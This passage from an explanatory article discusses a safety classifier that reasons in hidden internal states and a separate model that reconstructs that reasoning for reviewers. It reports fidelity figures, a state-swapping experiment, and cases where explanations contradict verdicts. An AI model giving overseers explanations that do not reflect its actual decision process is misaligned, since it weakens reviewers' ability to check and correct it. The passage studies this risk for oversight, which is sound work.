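If a reviewer asks for an explanation, a second set of trained weights reads the stored internal states and writes out the reasoning. This raises the total time to 2.8 seconds. The explanation comes after the verdict, and the model never uses it to revise the verdict.

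One annotator compared 100 reconstructions with the text ARBITER had written for the same prompts. The reconstructions preserved the meaning of the unsafe case in 95% of prompts, the safe case in 89% and the comparison in 84%, but preserved all three in only 72%. The reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-Guard's verdict 85% of the time. In the other 15%, a reviewer handling an appeal would receive an explanation that didn't support the decision.

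The researchers also tested whether the special tokens affect the verdict by replacing the internal states at those positions with states from a different prompt of similar length. States from a prompt with the same label raised the model's average confidence in the correct verdict, and states from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. The hidden reasoning therefore influences the decision.

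This doesn't prove that the reconstructed text describes that influence. Islam and colleagues trained the reconstruction to match ARBITER's words, and its input also includes the original prompt. It could produce a convincing argument about trespass from the prompt alone, even if the special tokens carried only a general signal of danger. ARBITER's own text is also an uncertain standard, because it contradicted ARBITER's verdict in about 15% of the outputs that annotators checked.

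A reconstruction can't establish why the model decided as it did, but it can give a reviewer a starting point for checking the decision against the policy. If the text contradicts the verdict, the reviewer has good reason to look again. A stricter test would combine the researchers' two experiments by swapping in the internal states from another prompt and then requesting an explanation. If the verdict changed but the model still wrote the same argument about trespass, the explanation would come from the prompt rather than from the reasoning behind the verdict.
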